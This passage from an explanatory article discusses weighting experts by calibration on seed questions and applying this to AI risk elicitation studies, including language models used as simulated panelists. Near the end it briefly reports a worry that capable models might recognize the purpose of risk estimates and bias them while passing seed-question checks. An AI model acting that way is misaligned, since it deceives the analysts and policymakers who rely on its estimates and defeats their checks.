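Calleo simulated panels of eight experts with 20 related seed questions and tested the pools on 40 new questions. In one panel, half the experts were miscalibrated, and in the other, only two were mildly miscalibrated. When the seed questions were strongly dependent, about a quarter of the calibrated experts without special information scored below 0.05. Correcting the score reduced this to 9% but did not improve the forecasts. The table shows the forecasting error relative to equal weights, so a value below 1 means a smaller error than with equal weights.

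| Performance weights | Half miscalibrated | Mostly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Usual score, no cutoff | 0.834 | 0.808 |
| Corrected score, no cutoff | 0.858 | 0.829 |
| Usual score, optimized cutoff | 0.960 | 0.945 |
| Corrected score, optimized cutoff | 0.977 | 0.964 |

Correcting for dependence weakens the evidence against every expert, so the miscalibrated experts regain some weight. In the first panel without a cutoff, their share of the weight rose from 19% to 26%. The usual score exaggerates the differences between experts, but this did little harm in these simulations because most of the experts with low scores really were worse. Calleo built lasting differences between experts into the panels, so the simulations can't show whether real experts have them.

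The cutoff made far more difference than the correction. Optimizing the cutoff on the seed questions gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts and lost most of the advantage over equal weights. Without a cutoff, performance weights reduced the error by 14% to 19%. This is a good reason to try performance weights without a cutoff, and to be suspicious when one expert gets all the weight.

In real studies, dependence between seed questions can change the weights noticeably. Calleo recalculated the weights in 45 published studies, assuming that the seed questions held 80% as much information as independent ones. In 29% of the studies, more than 5% of the total weight moved between experts. When Calleo assumed half as much information, this happened in 44% of the studies, and a different expert received the most weight in 9%.

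Dependence between questions also makes the cross-validation results less certain. A random split puts related questions in both the training and test sets, so an expert who happened to be right about a global shock does well in both. Calleo recommends keeping related questions in the same set. The analysis of 49 studies used every possible 80% split, so it probably overstates how well performance weights would do on new questions wherever its seed questions were related.

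## What does the result mean for asking experts about the future of AI?

Studies of AI risk depend heavily on expert judgment, because the events that cause the most concern have not happened. The recent projects described below all gave their experts equal weight, and none first scored them on questions with known answers. If AI experts differ in calibration as much as experts in other fields, people who misjudge their own uncertainty influenced the published figures as much as anyone else. It is very uncertain whether they do, because the luck hypothesis was never tested on an AI panel, and results for policy panels, perhaps the closest match, were inconclusive.

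### How AI studies combine judgments now

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with help from a large language model. For each of five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, the experts were told to assume it was the hardest task the model could solve. They were also told that a group without a model would succeed 25% of the time. Seven experts stayed to the end. The organizers dropped two who had misread the question and averaged the remaining estimates.

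The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed. On a task that had taken the fastest human team about four hours, three experts in the first group gave final answers of 60%, 55% and 60%, while two in the second group both gave 33%. The first group thought that a model this capable would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought that isolated puzzles were weak evidence about messy real attacks. The average is 48%, which isn't close to any expert's answer and depends on how many experts came from each group. With two from the first group and three from the second, it would have been about 43%. Discussion had brought the answers within each group closer together, but it couldn't show which group was right.

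Later that year, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, described a fuller procedure based on the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts first answer alone, giving a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the true value. The organizers take the medians of these answers, but only to guide a discussion, after which the experts privately revise their estimates. For the final result, a computer repeatedly picks one expert at random and runs the risk model with that expert's revised estimates. Every expert has the same chance of selection, so this is a linear pool with equal weights. The experts do some calibration exercises, but these are for training and don't affect the weights.

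In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues used this procedure with nine experts to model ransomware attacks on small companies. They checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.80 across experts. This tests deference to the group, so an expert who confidently and correctly disagreed with the group would score badly. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that all the experts might be far from the truth.

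The largest of these projects is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). In the published figures, which are averages, 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, assuming no new safety measures.

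### Opinion survey or risk estimate?

Cooke and colleagues distinguish expert surveys from structured expert judgment. A survey measures what experts think, so it makes sense to count everyone equally, as in an opinion poll. Structured expert judgment uses experts to estimate an unknown quantity, so their accuracy matters more than how well they represent their profession.

The study of 272 experts is somewhere in between. Saeri and colleagues write that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". But they compare the figures with thresholds used in risk management, under which a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable. That comparison makes sense only if the averages estimate the risk itself.

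For dangerous AI capabilities, the average probability of catastrophe was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval describes uncertainty about the average opinion, and asking more experts would narrow it even if they were all wrong. Saeri and colleagues note that they did not choose their panelists for their forecasting records, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) do.

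### What a scored AI panel would look like

Adding seed questions to a project like the ransomware study would be fairly cheap. Each expert there already had to make 50 estimates over weeks or months. Ten more would add a fifth to the work, and some of the answers would arrive before the project ended. A suitable set might look like this:

| Subject | Seed questions, each for a set date within a few months |
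|---|---|
| AI capabilities | Top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index; longest task that the best public model can complete half the time, as measured by the evaluator METR; best result on a new hacking benchmark |
| Business | Quarterly revenue of a leading AI company; weekly users of its main product |
| Security | New software vulnerabilities recorded; ransomware attacks reported; median ransom paid |
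| Effects on people | Success rate of novices with AI help in a forthcoming trial; success rate of those without it |

The trials are especially useful because they are close to the target questions. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say they hope to register predictions for such trials in advance, and they think this may be the least noisy check available. They propose it as a test of the risk model, but researchers could also use the results to score the experts.

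Suppose an analyst asks three experts to predict the top score six months from now on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. The top score turns out to be 174. All the numbers in this example are invented, including the experts' results on the other nine questions.

| | Expert C | Expert D | Expert E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 162, 166, 172 | 164, 170, 178 | 158, 171, 190 |
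| Position of the true value, 174 | Above the 95th | Between median and 95th | Between median and 95th |
| True answers in the four bins, all ten questions | 0, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0, 5, 5, 0 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.0006 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Average information score | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Performance weight | 0.1% | 53% | 47% |

We can learn very little from the index question alone. D and E get the same result on it, although E's range is more than twice as wide. Over all ten questions, E's wide ranges lead to a slightly higher accuracy score than D's and a much lower information score, and the two end up with similar weights. The scoring mainly removes C, whose ranges missed half the true values.

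### One surprise, many misses

All five of C's misses are in the same direction, so they may come from the single mistake of expecting AI to progress more slowly than it did. Such surprises do happen. Barrett and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, solved about 20% of the Cybench tasks, and that by October Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. Someone who didn't expect that jump would probably have underestimated progress on other tests too, and perhaps AI companies' revenue.

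In the extreme case, a single trend determines all ten answers, and every true value lands in the same bin. Even if that bin is between the median and the 95th percentile, so that all ten ranges contain the truth, the accuracy score is only 0.0012. Real questions are less closely linked, but scoring a panel only on the pace of progress would mostly reward whoever had the right view of that year's pace, and C might have come first in a slower year.

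The analyst can reduce this problem by limiting the number of questions about capabilities and by scoring the same experts over several periods, ideally both fast and slow ones. It would also be sensible to avoid a strict cutoff, which did poorly in Calleo's simulations and could let one surprise remove most of the panel.

### From next quarter to 2030

An expert who predicts next quarter's benchmark scores well may have no special insight into catastrophes. Short-term forecasts mostly extend existing trends, while the chance of a disaster by 2030 also depends on how criminals, companies and governments respond to systems that don't exist yet. Scoring experts may still be useful, because the Classical Model mainly tests whether people know the limits of their knowledge, and this skill could carry over even where knowledge of the subject does not. But the tests of the luck hypothesis don't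 show that it carries over from forecasts months ahead to forecasts years ahead.

A panel could start to find out by including questions that resolve after one, two and three years. If weights based on the first few months still beat equal weights on the three-year questions, the panel would have some reason to use them for questions about 2030.

The same panel could compare different kinds of experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists. Some thought good generalist forecasters could compete with domain experts on certain tasks, while others doubted this would apply to highly technical questions about AI. Giving generalists and domain experts the same seed questions would be a better way to choose between them than arguing about their credentials.

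Yes-or-no events, such as whether a catastrophe happens, are harder to score because an expert can't give percentiles for them. An analyst can ask for a quantity instead, such as the number of deaths or the financial loss. The five levels of harm that Saeri and colleagues used come close to this, but they combine deaths, money, privacy and damage to democracy, so people could disagree about which level had occurred.

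Scoring the probabilities directly requires many events. Suppose one expert gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. If it doesn't happen, the evidence favors the first expert by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. The evidence would favor that expert by 20 to 1 only after 32 such disasters, all independent, had failed to happen. Jackson and colleagues also point out that waiting for catastrophes to check a risk model defeats the model's purpose. They recommend testing parts of the model instead, for example against trials of how much AI helps novices.

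### Language models as panelists

Simulated panels avoid the shortage of experts. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave a language model five personas, including a malware analyst and a security compliance officer. The personas made separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of each other's arguments and revised their estimates.

To check accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and had the personas estimate it, in a single round, from the other agents' results. Across three benchmarks, the average errors of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, while guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. But the personas' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated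 confidence intervals, and the Classical Model uses experts' ranges to score them.

On one benchmark, the error was largest when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Forecasts of the best future AI systems are always about systems better than any seen so far, so the average error probably understates how far off the method would be in predicting progress.

Scoring could work better for simulated panels than for human ones. A model can answer hundreds of seed questions, which would remove much of the noise in a ten-question test, provided the answers aren't in its training data. The analyst should probably weight different models rather than different personas, because five personas on one model are much closer to one expert than to five. In one comparison, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task before they read the summary and 0.5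 after. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after.

Simulated and human panels can disagree widely. In the ransomware study by Barrett and colleagues, the simulated experts' estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average for probabilities, but up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. As a result, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's. Nobody had scored the human experts, so there is little basis for preferring either estimate.

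Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the 2018 ice sheet study, whose experts did answer seed questions. The simulated panels' median estimates of sea-level rise for 2050 under high warming were about 65 millimeters, while the human panel's was 120. The human panel's median was similar with equal and performance weights, so the weighting doesn't explain the gap.

Jackson and colleagues call calibrating model-generated estimates against ground truth "a key unresolved challenge". They also worry that using AI systems to estimate the dangers of AI systems is circular. More capable models might recognize what the estimates are for and bias them. Seed questions would offer limited protection against this, because a model could answer them accurately and still distort its answers about catastrophe.

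### Separating ignorance from probability

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, proposes asking experts for more than a probability. Lohn imagines a die with three visible sides, one showing a star and two blank, and three unknown sides. Someone who goes by the visible sides would put the chance of a star at 1/3. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the "belief" in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is due to ignorance about the other three sides.

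Each expert would divide a total of 1 among certainty that an AI catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. The implied probability is C/(C + N). An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance gives a 25% probability of catastrophe, and so does one with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and ignorance of 0.996. A policymaker would want to know which of these experts gave the estimate, but an average of probabilities doesn't show how much ignorance is behind it.

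Combining these judgments is difficult. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they treat the remainder as ignorance, their combined belief is 32%, higher than either expert's own. If they treat it as certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2%, lower than either. A linear pool with equal weights would give 17.5%. The 32% and 4.2% figures both depend on the experts having independent evidence, which is doubtful for people who read the same papers about AI. Lohn suggests a different rule for experts who share their evidence, and accepts that some rules can produce paradoxical results.

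The proposal does have one advantage over performance weights. Performance weights add up to one even if every expert did badly on the seed questions, so the least bad expert can decide the answer. Lohn's method lets the analyst discount an unreliable expert, which turns part of that expert's certainty into ignorance. At 30% reliability, an expert who was 20% certain of catastrophe and 80% certain of no catastrophe would be left with 6% for catastrophe, 24% for no catastrophe and 70% ignorance. If a whole panel of AI experts failed its seed questions, the combined answer could then be mostly ignorance. The 30% is only an illustration, though, and an analyst couldn't replace it with an expert's statistical accuracy, because that is a p-value and not the probability that the expert is right.
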